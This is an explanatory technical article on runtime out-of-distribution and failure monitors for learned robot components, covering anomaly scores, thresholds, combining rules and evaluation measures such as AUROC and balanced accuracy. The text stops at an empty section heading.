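# Runtime Out-of-Distribution Detection for Robots: Anomaly Scores, Thresholds and Safety

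## What does a runtime out-of-distribution monitor do on a robot?

A runtime out-of-distribution monitor is software that runs alongside a robot's learned components and raises an alarm when conditions stop resembling those in which the robot has worked reliably. A learned component gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network that interprets camera images or chooses the robot's movements. Such networks can behave unreliably on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data used to train or validate them. The monitor does not change the component. It turns each observation, or the robot's own behaviour, into a single number and triggers some safer behaviour when that number exceeds a limit. Researchers have built such monitors for drones, self-driving cars and robot arms.

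### The learned component and its limits

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors record an observation, its software computes an action, its motors carry out the action, and the next observation depends on that action. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use learned components in this loop. In its delivery drone example, the software is divided into modules. A perception system builds a picture of the drone's surroundings, a prediction module estimates how other objects will move, a planner picks a course, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. In its household robot arm example, a single network, called the policy, maps observations directly to movements. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are also policies. They are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

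When the drone's perception system misses a tree, the planner plans a path as if the tree weren't there, and at high speed one missed detection can make a collision unavoidable. A policy's errors tend to build up instead, because each slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a position a little further from its training examples, where the next movement is likely to be worse.

A robot's model learns from a finite sample of data, so it can fail on new inputs for more than one reason. Conditions may shift, as when engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. Even without a shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs because the training set had few examples of them. Sinha and colleagues add two complications peculiar to robots. A training set mixes images from many trips and many kinds of weather, but a car on one trip will probably meet only one kind of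 weather, so its inputs over an hour don't resemble a random draw from the training set. A robot can also cause a shift by its own behaviour. If a drone learned how others react to it while it was flying slowly, its predictions may be dangerously wrong when it flies aggressively.

Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. Agia's Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes current VLA policies as highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting, and even to the phrasing of the instruction. Agia argues that a deployed robot will eventually meet situations that cause it to make errors, however much data it was trained on. This is a judgement about open-ended environments, not a measured result, but it is the premise of all runtime monitoring.

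### The four parts of a monitor

A monitor has four parts, which work in sequence. The first is a representation of the input. A raw camera image holds too many numbers for direct comparison, so the monitor commonly passes it through a neural network that returns an embedding, a vector of numbers in which similar scenes should lie close together. Next comes the anomaly score, written s(o) for an observation o: one number, higher when the observation is less like nominal data, meaning observations that engineers recorded while the robot worked reliably. The threshold, τ, turns the score into a yes-or-no answer by a simple rule:

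alarm if s(o) > τ

The last part is the fallback, the action that follows an alarm.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), for example, introduces a monitor called AESOP and tests it on a small quadrotor with a downward-facing camera. The quadrotor had to land on a red box surrounded by harmless clutter, including a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill. To collect nominal data, the team flew the quadrotor in circles over this scene and stored the camera's recordings.

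During a landing, an object detector turns each image into short descriptions of visible objects and their locations, such as whether something is on the red box or on the ground. A small language model converts these descriptions into an embedding. The paper's simplest anomaly score is the negative of the highest similarity between the new embedding and any stored one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold τ is −0.90. On a normal approach, the highest similarity is 0.96, so the score is −0.96 and the quadrotor keeps descending. If another quadrotor is sitting on the red box, the highest similarity may be only 0.81. The score is then −0.81, which is above τ, so the monitor raises an alarm.

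Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each stored observation against all the others and taking a high quantile of the scores, the 95th percentile in their tests on written scenes. About 5% of the stored observations then score above the threshold, which corresponds to a target false-alarm rate of α = 0.05. (They use α for the quantile itself, so their α is 0.95.) Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from ranked scores, can turn such a quantile into a guarantee under stated assumptions.

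In AESOP, an alarm starts a slower query to a larger language model, which took about three seconds on average, while the flight planner keeps the escape routes reachable. The larger model then decides whether the aircraft should carry on, land on a blue box, or hover in a holding zone. When a second quadrotor was on the red box, the aircraft diverted to the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it went to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm, and the larger model correctly let the landing proceed. These flights show that the parts can work together on real hardware, but there were too few to give a failure rate.

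Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that most studies of such monitors stop at flagging a problem, without addressing what the system should do next. Where a fallback exists, it often means handing control to a human driver or braking hard. A handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be the wrong response on a motorway.

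### Why most monitors learn from nominal data alone

Training a classifier to recognise failures is difficult because there are too few examples to learn from. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* observes that damage to a robot or its surroundings can cost so much that even rare failures are unacceptable, so the robot has to recognise a hazard before its first serious accident. In 2022 Sinha and colleagues pointed out that uploading data only after incidents also yields too little to learn from, because reliability requirements make failures of the whole system extremely rare even when its learned parts often err.

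The failures that engineers collect may not include the ones a robot later encounters. A classifier trained to recognise a dozen kinds of obstruction on a landing pad may not recognise a thirteenth. Nominal data is easier to collect because every uneventful flight adds more. Agia's monitors for robot arms also rely on nominal data, in this case from successful runs (a run is one execution of a task from start to end). Engineers validate the policy on cases it should handle, keep the successful runs, and calibrate the monitor on those.

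Some monitors learn from failures. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues includes one for self-driving cars that learns from the sequences leading up to past disengagements, when the automated system gave up control. This approach needs a fleet that produces many disengagements and a safety driver to make them survivable.

Engineers can estimate how often a monitor trained only on nominal data will raise a false alarm, because they have plenty of normal operation to test it on. But they can't use that data to estimate how many failures the monitor will miss.

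### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and failing tasks

The word "anomaly" covers three different targets, and a monitor that does well on one may do badly on another.

An input is unusual if it differs from the nominal or training data, whether or not the robot can handle it. The keyboard beside the landing box, for example, was unusual but harmless.

A wrong output is an error by the learned component, whether or not the input was unusual. Ferreira and colleagues call an input that produces one "out-of-model-scope". Some unusual inputs are certain to produce errors. For example, a network that sorts street scenes into a fixed list of categories cannot label a dog correctly if the list has no category for dogs. Familiar inputs can produce errors too. The best image classifier that the survey cites for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reached close to 91% accuracy on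 test images assumed to come from the same distribution as its training images. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would have no reason to flag the roughly one image in eleven that the classifier got wrong. For a network that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, every answer is off by some amount, so engineers must first decide how large an error counts as wrong.

A failing task is a run that will end without success if the robot carries on. In Agia's definition of the detection problem, a task has at most H steps, and at each step t the detector receives the observations and actions so far. It must classify the run as "failure" if the policy would fail by continuing for the remaining H − t steps, and as "ok" otherwise. A single image may not be enough to tell. For example, a robot arm can stall in front of a box it should close while every frame looks like part of a normal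 attempt, so the detector has to compare frames to notice the lack of progress.

### Judging the component or judging the robot

To detect wrong outputs, engineers judge a component by itself, comparing its answers with correct ones input by input. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2022 that roboticists should judge the whole system by whether the robot stays safe and competent while acting on those answers. In their drone example, the perception network makes an error when it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, but this is much less likely to cause a crash than failing to detect a nearby tree. How much an error matters depends on what the robot is doing at the time. They cite work on a self-driving car in which the obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

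A robot can also be in danger when all its components are working correctly. The AESOP paper gives the example of an air taxi whose vision system accurately locates a landing pad, with high confidence, on the roof of a burning building. Landing there would be a disaster, but a monitor that checks only the pad detector would not raise an alarm.

The system view is the one that matters for safety, but it is harder to test. A component test needs only a set of labelled images, which researchers can reuse for many detectors. A system test needs a robot or a simulator in which the monitor's alarms change what happens next. Component tests can miss safety problems, however. Ferreira and colleagues report a comparison in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline testing had not identified.

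### Counting alarms

Evaluation begins with four counts, whatever the target. A true positive is an alarm when the target is present, and a false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm when it is absent. A miss, or false negative, is no alarm when the target is present, and a true negative is no alarm when it is absent. The numbers below are from an invented example of 1,000 landings, 40 of which had an obstructed pad.

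| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pad obstructed (40) | 34 true positives | 6 misses |
| Pad clear (960) | 48 false alarms | 912 true negatives |

The false-alarm rate is the share of clear landings that set off an alarm. Here it is 48 out of 960, or 5%. The miss rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Raising τ reduces false alarms but tends to add misses.

Any such table depends on the unit of counting and on what the monitor is meant to detect. This table counts landings, whereas many studies count single images. Agia counts runs, so an alarm at any point in a failed run is a true positive, and a successful run is a true negative only if the monitor never raised an alarm. The alarm over the keyboard was a true positive if the monitor is meant to flag unusual inputs, but a false positive if it is meant to predict failed landings. A published detection rate therefore means little unless the reader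 knows what the researchers counted as an anomaly.

### Origins

The idea predates modern deep learning. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau also trained the network to reproduce its input image from its own compressed internal representation. It could do this well only for roads like those in its training set, so a poor reproduction suggested that the road was unfamiliar. Over a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and ended as a two-lane street, the correlation between reconstruction error and steering error was 0.92.

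That figure comes from one short stretch of road, and Pomerleau credited it to the network's few internal units and narrow range of training situations. The vehicle used the score to drive faster when the reconstruction was good, and it could switch between networks trained for different roads by choosing the one that reproduced the scene best. It did not use the score to raise an alarm.

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that steered by camera using a deep neural network. A second network, an autoencoder that compresses and reproduces its input, checked whether each image was novel, meaning unlike the training data. If it was, the robot reverted to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on the learned predictions. In familiar types of environment, the learned predictions let the robot travel 50% faster than it did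 under the cautious behaviour alone.

Richter and Roy concluded that such a robot could go into arbitrary environments without concern for whether it had the right training. This is true only if the autoencoder flags every image on which the steering network is unreliable, and a familiar-looking image with a wrong prediction would go undetected. The cautious behaviour also let the robot gather training data safely in new places. Richter's thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, paired the detector with automatic labelling of that data, so that the robot could start with no training and learn new types of environment as it went. Because what counts as novel then changes with experience, the detector needs updating along with the network it monitors.

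## How is an anomaly score computed?

Pomerleau, and later Richter and Roy, used a network's error in reconstructing its own input as the anomaly score. Most current monitors use other scores. Some measure the distance from the input's embedding to stored nominal embeddings. Others use an extra model trained on nominal data and measure how poorly a new input fits it, and still others examine the actions the policy is about to take. Most of these scores need no examples of failure, but they differ in how much computation they need and which failures they miss.

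### Distances between embeddings

For a new embedding e and N stored nominal embeddings eᵢ, the simplest score in the AESOP drone monitor has this formula:

s(e) = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths. This score needs a store of nominal observations but no training. At runtime, it requires one pass through the embedding network plus N comparisons. With a small language model of about 120 million parameters, Sinha and colleagues computed the score 20 times a second on an Nvidia Jetson, a computer small enough to fit on a robot.

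Its weakness is that a single match is enough to make an observation look normal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five best matches to a new scene have similarities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.78, and that the 0.95 comes from one odd recording that slipped into the nominal data. The best match makes the scene look familiar. The mean over the k nearest entries is harder to fool:

s(e) = −(1/k) × (sum of the k highest similarities)

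With k = 5 the mean similarity is only 0.82. But a larger k also makes a legitimate situation look unusual if the robot recorded it only twice. In tests on written scenes from an air taxi's flights, Sinha and colleagues compared scores based on the 1, 3, 5 and 10 closest entries. When the store was small, using only the closest entry worked poorly for most language models, while 3, 5 and 10 all worked well. When the store covered every nominal concept, the choice changed results by about five percentage points or less for three of the four models.

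Cosine similarity also treats all directions in the embedding space alike, although nominal embeddings may vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It uses the mean μ of the nominal embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

d(e) = √( (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) )

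Suppose nominal embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. In Euclidean distance, the point (3, 0) is 3 from the mean and the point (0, 1.5) is 1.5 from it. The coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the first point is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 1.5/0.5 = 3. These are their Mahalanobis distances, and they reverse the order. The second point is more unusual because nominal data almost never lies that far from the mean in that direction.

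At runtime the monitor needs only μ and Σ⁻¹, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of stored observations. But estimating Σ takes a lot of data. For an embedding of 500 numbers, the matrix has 125,250 distinct entries. Sinha and colleagues found that this score also did poorly for most models when data was scarce. The formula also assumes that nominal data forms one cloud around its mean. If a drone has flown only at noon and at midnight, the mean may correspond to something like dusk, which would then get the lowest score.

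Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, adapted the Mahalanobis distance to VLA models. These models output a chunk, which is a sequence of H future actions, and just before the last layer they hold one feature vector for each action in the chunk. The models in the study produce actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually moves it until it becomes an action. The feature vectors therefore change with the noise even when the camera image stays the same. To remove this variation, the monitor computes the features with one noise sample that never changes. It then finds a separate mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ for each position j in the chunk, using the data on which engineers finetuned the model for its task. The score is the largest squared distance at any position:

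s(o) = maxⱼ (fⱼ(o) − μⱼ)ᵀ (Σⱼ + λI)⁻¹ (fⱼ(o) − μⱼ)

Here fⱼ(o) is the feature vector at position j, and λI adds a small constant λ to the diagonal so that the matrix can be inverted safely. Preparation took a little over an hour for one task, nearly all of it spent running the model over the finetuning data. At runtime, computing the features takes one extra pass through the model, which can run in parallel with the choice of actions. The main obstacle is that the method needs the finetuning data, which a company that buys a finished model may not have.

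When nominal data forms several clusters, a monitor can instead measure the distance to the nearest of several centres. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such score, PCA-kmeans. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which the nominal embeddings vary most. K-means clustering then groups the shortened embeddings around 64 centres, and the score is the Euclidean distance from a new embedding to the nearest centre. This takes little compute because the monitor makes only 64 comparisons, however large the data set was.

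However, PCA can discard the directions that reveal an anomaly. If it kept only the first coordinate in the example above, the point (0, 1.5) would be reduced to 0, the same as the mean. The name can also be misleading, because Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use "PCA K-means" for a version that does need failure data, with one centre for nominal behaviour and one for failures.

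### Models trained on nominal data

How well a distance works as an anomaly score depends on the embedding space in which the monitor measures it. Another approach is to train a model on nominal data and use its errors, or the probability it assigns to an input, as the score.

Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, so it computes an arbitrary but fixed function. Engineers train the predictor network f to reproduce the target's outputs on nominal data. The score is the gap between them:

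s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The predictor is trained only on nominal inputs, so its outputs should differ more from the target's on unfamiliar ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use this score in FIPER, a monitor they present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Both networks receive the embedding that the policy uses. Reusing the policy's trained encoder let the researchers train the predictor on 50 successful runs in simulation and only 10 on real robots. A version that Xu and colleagues tested also takes the planned actions as input and squares the difference between the two networks' outputs.

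The score takes little computation at runtime, but it is sensitive to network size. A predictor that is too small will make errors on nominal inputs. One that generalises too well may also match the target on unfamiliar inputs, and nothing in its training prevents this. Römer and colleagues made the predictor slightly larger than the target, with six layers instead of four.

A normalizing flow estimates how probable an observation is under the nominal distribution. It is an invertible function f that engineers train to turn nominal data into samples from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The probability density of an observation x then follows from the change-of-variables rule:

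p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is the Gaussian density, and the determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. For example, suppose x is one-dimensional and its nominal values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Then f(x) = x/2 turns them into a standard Gaussian, and the determinant is 1/2. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), which is 1.61 at x = 0 and 6.11 at x = 6.

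Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, apply a flow to the movement of objects instead of to whole images. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model, SAM2, outlines the objects relevant to the task in each video frame.
2. The monitor samples points inside each outline and collects them over a short window of frames.
3. The flow maps these points to a Gaussian. The mapping depends on the robot's joints, gripper and pose and on a vector that stands for the current task.
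4. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the points, given that robot state and task.

Each stage of the flow splits the window into an earlier and a later half. It leaves the earlier half unchanged and uses it, together with the robot's state and the task, to compute how to scale and shift the later half. This keeps the function invertible and makes the determinant easy to calculate.

Conditioning on the robot's state matters because the same object position can be normal at one moment and wrong at another. A cup standing still on a table is normal before a grasp, but it is wrong if the arm lifts with its gripper open and the cup stays on the table. The flow learned from 50 successful demonstrations of each task. Zhou and colleagues report a response within 100 milliseconds. The score relies on SAM2 finding the right objects, so errors in the outlines cause errors in the score.

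Ward and colleagues cite earlier findings that flows can give anomalous data a high likelihood, because they tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what an image shows. RC-NF avoids raw pixels by feeding its flow object positions, but this doesn't guarantee that every anomaly will get a low likelihood.

Computing the stretching term can also be difficult. In a continuous flow, which moves data along a smooth path instead of through separate stages, the determinant becomes an integral that is hard to estimate when observations contain hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues therefore drop this term in their logpZO score. They train a flow-matching network v to carry nominal observations towards Gaussian noise. For a new observation o, they compute its image Z in the noise space and take the squared norm:

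s(o) = ‖Z‖²

A Gaussian's density falls with distance from its centre, so a large norm suggests an unlikely observation. Computing each score took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds on a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

Xu and colleagues describe two ways to obtain Z, which measure slightly different things. If the monitor follows the flow along its whole path, Z should resemble a Gaussian sample whenever o is nominal. In their task of placing a square nut on a peg, an observation has 274 numbers, so the squared norm of Z for a nominal observation would average about 274. Their step-by-step procedure instead takes a single step, Z = o + v(o, 0). During training, the network's target at this starting point is noise minus o. If the noise is independent of o and averages zero, the best possible prediction is −o, which makes Z zero. In that case, the one-step score measures the size of the network's error,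 and is closer to the reconstruction error that Richter and Roy used than to a likelihood.

A world model predicts what a robot will observe next from its recent observations and actions. Ward and colleagues trained one on nominal runs only. It works on images that a pretrained Nvidia network has already compressed, so it needs fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. For each number in the next compressed image, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ. This gives two scores:

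- the average of all the σ values, which measures how uncertain the prediction is;
- the squared difference between the predicted and the actual compressed image, which measures how wrong it was.

The uncertainty score is available immediately, while the error score requires the next observation. But the network learned its σ values from nominal data, and that training doesn't guarantee that they rise on other data. When Ward and colleagues simulated a disc pushing a T-shaped block, the σ values generally did rise after they recoloured the block or reduced its friction. Seligmann and colleagues object that scores based on predicting future observations need an extra model, and are computationally demanding and noisy when those observations are images.

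An ensemble gives another measure of uncertainty. Engineers train M world models on the same nominal data from different random starting weights. The score is the spread of their predictions ẑₘ around the average prediction z̄:

s = (1/M) × Σₘ ‖ẑₘ − z̄‖²

The models in an ensemble have all learned to match the same outcomes on nominal data, so they should agree there. On other data, little makes them agree. If three models predict that a block will be 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres from the gripper, the score is about 0.007. If they predict 8, 10 and 13 centimetres, it is about 4.2. An ensemble of M models needs M times as much computation for both training and prediction, which is partly why Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison. Models with the same design and data can also share a mistake, in which case they agree and the score stays low.

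### Scores from the policy's planned actions

Scores based on observations react to unusual scenes, even those the policy can handle. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, simulated two robots closing a box and changed the size of the box. Three scores based on embedding similarity then raised an alarm in every successful run. An alternative is to look for signs of trouble in the policy's actions.

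This is possible because many policies plan further ahead than they act. A policy might output a chunk of 16 actions, carry out eight, and then compute a new chunk of 16. The last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same time steps, so a monitor can compare them. Many policies are also generative, meaning they draw each chunk at random from a learned distribution. If the training demonstrations pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, two chunks drawn from the same image may point in opposite directions, and both may be fine.

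Agia and colleagues allow for this randomness by comparing distributions instead of single chunks. Their score, called STAC, works as follows. Each time the policy plans, the monitor draws a batch of chunks. It takes the part of this batch that overlaps with the previous batch and computes a statistical distance D between the two. One choice of D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether samples resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble those in the other batch. The monitor then adds up the distances from the start of the run:

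s(t) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

D stays small while the policy keeps the same mixture of left and right plans, and is large each time the plans swing from mostly left to mostly right or back. The running total also detects a policy whose plans jitter slightly throughout the run. However, it grows with time even when nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues found that such totals did much better on tasks where failed runs last far longer than successful ones, and concluded that the totals detect failures mainly by the length of the run.

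Researchers disagree about how much computing time STAC adds. Agia and colleagues call it negligible, since a GPU can draw the batch of samples in parallel. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per time step with a batch of 256, about 40 times as long as logpZO, and left STAC out of their tests on real robots. Seligmann and colleagues found that drawing even 32 samples from large VLA models was too slow for real-time control.

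FIPER's action-chunk entropy is also computed from a batch of samples, but it measures how scattered the planned actions are at one moment at a time. The monitor divides the range of actions into bins, finds the share p of samples in each bin, and computes −Σ p log p. Variance would be a poor measure of this scatter. Suppose eight sampled movements range from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If four are at −1 and four at 1, the policy has two clear options. If the eight are spread evenly from −1 to 1, it has no clear options, yet the variance falls from 1 to 0.43. Entropy, computed with eight bins, correctly rises from log 2 = 0.69 to log 8 = 2.08.

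For a chunk of H actions, the score is the sum of the entropies at each step:

s = Ê₁ + Ê₂ + … + Ê_H

Römer and colleagues treat the steps and the dimensions of movement separately because estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples. As a result, the score ignores how movements at different steps or in different directions depend on each other. It can also rise for a while in a successful run, for example where the human demonstrations were inconsistent. Drawing the samples takes computing time, and they warn that this time could grow for robots with many joints, such as humanoids.

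VLA-FAIL avoids drawing a batch. Its action-chunk consistency score uses only the chunks that the policy generates anyway. For every moment where the old and the new chunk overlap, it takes the absolute difference between the two planned positions of the robot's hand in each direction d. It divides this by v_d, the range of the new plan in that direction over the overlap, and averages the results:

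raw score = average of |old position − new position| / v_d

The division makes the same mismatch raise the score more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. A one-centimetre mismatch gives 0.1 if the plan covers ten centimetres, but 1 if it covers only one. A minimum value for v_d keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the robot is nearly still. Since a policy may sensibly change its plan once, the monitor smooths the score, weighting the previous smoothed value by 0.9 and the new score by 0.1. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score rises by only 0.1 at the first planning step and passes 0.5 at the seventh. The smoothing therefore reduces the effect of brief changes of plan but delays the alarm.

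Researchers disagree about whether one chunk is enough. Agia and colleagues argue that two single chunks can differ widely because of chance or a harmless switch between options, and a simple distance that ignored the statistics did badly in one of their tests. Seligmann and colleagues hypothesize that using only the actual chunks may cause fewer false alarms when a policy is choosing between options, because the score ignores plans the robot never pursued. Their score also adds little computation time. Together with the Mahalanobis score, it raised the time per action computation from 136 to 139 milliseconds on one VLA model and from 77 to 78 on another. It requires overlapping chunks, so it can't monitor a policy that carries out each chunk to the end before planning again.

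Scores based on consistency can also miss a policy that fails smoothly, for example by stopping in front of its target or by placing an object in the wrong spot without any change of plan. More computing won't fix this. In tests dominated by such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them.

### Scores from the objects in the scene

A robot that picks up a fork instead of a spoon may move exactly as it did in training, and the camera image barely changes. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) argue that action scores miss such errors because they don't account for the surroundings, while image scores react to irrelevant clutter and lighting changes. The researchers instead track the two-dimensional positions of the objects and the robot's hand, and compute one of two scores from these positions.

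The simpler score has two parts. For each object, the monitor measures the distance from its path to the closest path that an object with the same label took in any demonstration. It expresses this distance in standard deviations from the usual value and gives recent moments more weight. It then checks whether pairs of objects move together as they did in the demonstrations. In the formula, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the movements of objects i and j, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is its nominal value:

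s = Σᵢ (weighted path deviation of object i) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |ρᵢⱼ − ρ̄ᵢⱼ|

This score needs demonstrations but no training of its own, and each update of the path distances takes the same amount of computation throughout the run. The other score is the error of a neural network that predicts where each object will go next. Unlike a comparison of paths, it can represent a delay between an action and its effect, but it needs more demonstrations. Both depend on a tracker that can tell the objects apart. Rolland and colleagues left out tasks with cloth, liquids and other things that don't behave like separate rigid objects.

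### Combining scores with "and" or "or"

Because each score misses some failures, many monitors use two. Before combining them, a monitor often adds up each score over a short sliding window of the last w planning steps:

S(t) = s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − w + 1)

One odd image then has little effect on the sum, but several in a row raise it. Unlike STAC's running total, the sum covers only a recent window, so it doesn't keep growing with the length of the run.

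FIPER applies this to its random network distillation score and its entropy score, and raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds at the same time. Römer and colleagues chose this "and" rule because policies can often cope with an unusual scene and planned actions can be briefly scattered in a successful run. VLA-FAIL uses an "or" rule, raising an alarm when either its Mahalanobis score or its action-chunk consistency score reaches its threshold.

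The effect on errors follows from basic probability. Suppose detector A has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, and detector B has rates of 5% and 30%. In the table below, the first figure in each cell assumes that the detectors make errors independently, and the range gives the possible values if they don't.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25% (0–5%) | 44% (30–50%) |
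| A or B | 9.75% (5–10%) | 6% (0–20%) |

An "and" rule raises no more false alarms than the better of its two detectors, but it misses at least as many failures. An "or" rule misses no more failures than the better detector, but it raises at least as many false alarms. These limits assume that each detector produces one result per run. FIPER is stricter than a per-run "and" rule because its two scores must be high at the same moment. If the scene looks unusual early in a run and the actions become scattered only later, FIPER may raise no alarm even though each score passed its threshold at some point.

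Römer and colleagues measured the trade-off by running FIPER's two scores under both rules on five tasks. With one constant threshold per score, the "and" rule gave false alarms in 13% of successful runs and missed 41% of failures. The "or" rule missed only 7% of failures but gave false alarms in 57% of successful runs. The pattern was the same with two other kinds of threshold, though the numbers differed. Römer and colleagues recommend the "or" rule where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. Rolland and colleagues call FIPER's "and" rule brittle, and the missed failures partly support that criticism.

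An "or" rule works best when its detectors catch different failures and each rarely raises a false alarm. Agia and colleagues designed their full monitor, Sentinel, on this principle. It runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that takes a video of the run so far and a description of the task, and outputs whether the robot is failing. Sentinel uses STAC to detect erratic movement, which needs a fast response, and the vision-language model to detect a lack of progress, where the model's average response time of 14 seconds matters less. In the tests where STAC alone caught 44% of failures, the two together caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

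Sentinel's results on the box-closing task also show how false alarms add up under an "or" rule. STAC alone flagged 6% of successful runs and the vision-language model flagged 9%, so the two together could flag at most 15%. Sentinel flagged 13%, close to that maximum, because the two detectors mostly raised false alarms in different runs.

In VLA-FAIL, the two scores also complement each other. Action-chunk consistency did well on tasks with fast, jerky movements. The Mahalanobis score was better when the policy kept repeating the same failed attempt or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the situation. Neither score is likely to flag a robot that stops smoothly or ignores its instruction, because both the features and the actions can look normal. No rule for combining the scores can detect a failure that both miss, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language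 model to catch such failures.

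## Which anomaly scores work best, and how are they compared?

Published comparisons of anomaly scores often differ on which one is best, partly because researchers measure success differently and partly because their robots, tasks and nominal data differ. A score can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so this section starts with the measures.

### AUROC, balanced accuracy and detection time

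The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) describes how well a score separates anomalies from nominal data over all possible thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate as the threshold τ falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal example, with ties counting as half:

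AUROC = P(s_anomaly > s_nominal) + ½ P(s_anomaly = s_nominal)

A score that ranks every anomaly above every nominal example has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers can use AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. But a robot has to use a threshold, and the score with the higher AUROC may perform worse at the threshold it uses.

Suppose two scores each rank 20 nominal runs and 10 failed ones from most to least anomalous. Score A puts two harmless but odd nominal runs first, then all 10 failures, then the other 18 nominal runs. Each failure outranks 18 of the 20 nominal runs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Score B puts seven failures first, then all 20 nominal runs, then the last three failures, perhaps because the robot stopped smoothly in those. Seven failures outrank every nominal run and three outrank none, so the AUROC is 0.70.

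| False-alarm rate | Failures caught by A | Failures caught by B | Balanced accuracy of A | Balanced accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 of 20) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| 10% (2 of 20) | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 95% | 80% |

Score A is clearly better if the robot can tolerate two false alarms in 20 runs, but useless if it can tolerate only one, because any threshold low enough to catch a failure also flags both odd runs. The AUROC averages over every false-alarm rate, including rates such as 60% that no operator would accept. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue in the AESOP paper that general measures of a score may not capture its effect on the whole robot, so they also measure accuracy at a fixed threshold.

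Balanced accuracy, shown in the last two columns, is one such measure:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of nominal runs without an alarm) / 2

Unlike plain accuracy, balanced accuracy gives anomalies and nominal runs equal weight, however rare the anomalies are. In the earlier example of 1,000 landings, 40 of them with an obstructed pad, the monitor was right 94.6% of the time, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 96% of the time. Their balanced accuracies are 90% and 50%, which is a fairer comparison.

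Some papers also report a "weighted accuracy", but they calculate it in two opposite ways. One version weights each class by how common it is, so it behaves like plain accuracy. Xu and colleagues, who test logpZO and other scores in their FAIL-Detect framework, instead multiply the detection rate by the share of runs that succeeded, which gives rare failures most of the weight. For a detector that catches four of the 10 failures in 100 runs and raises no false alarms, the first formula gives 94% and the second gives 46%.

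Detection time is the average time from the start of a run to the first alarm. An alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the glass. But detection time is not enough on its own, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run gets a perfect score. Seligmann and colleagues propose a penalised version, which scales each failed run to last from 0 to 1 and counts a missed failure as 1. If a monitor flags three failures at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and misses a fourth, its penalised detection time is 0.475, whereas the average over the three alarms alone would be 0.3. They plot this time against precision, the share of alarms that are correct, at each useful threshold. The area under that curve is low only if the monitor is both early and precise.

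### Nominal coverage and the choice of formula

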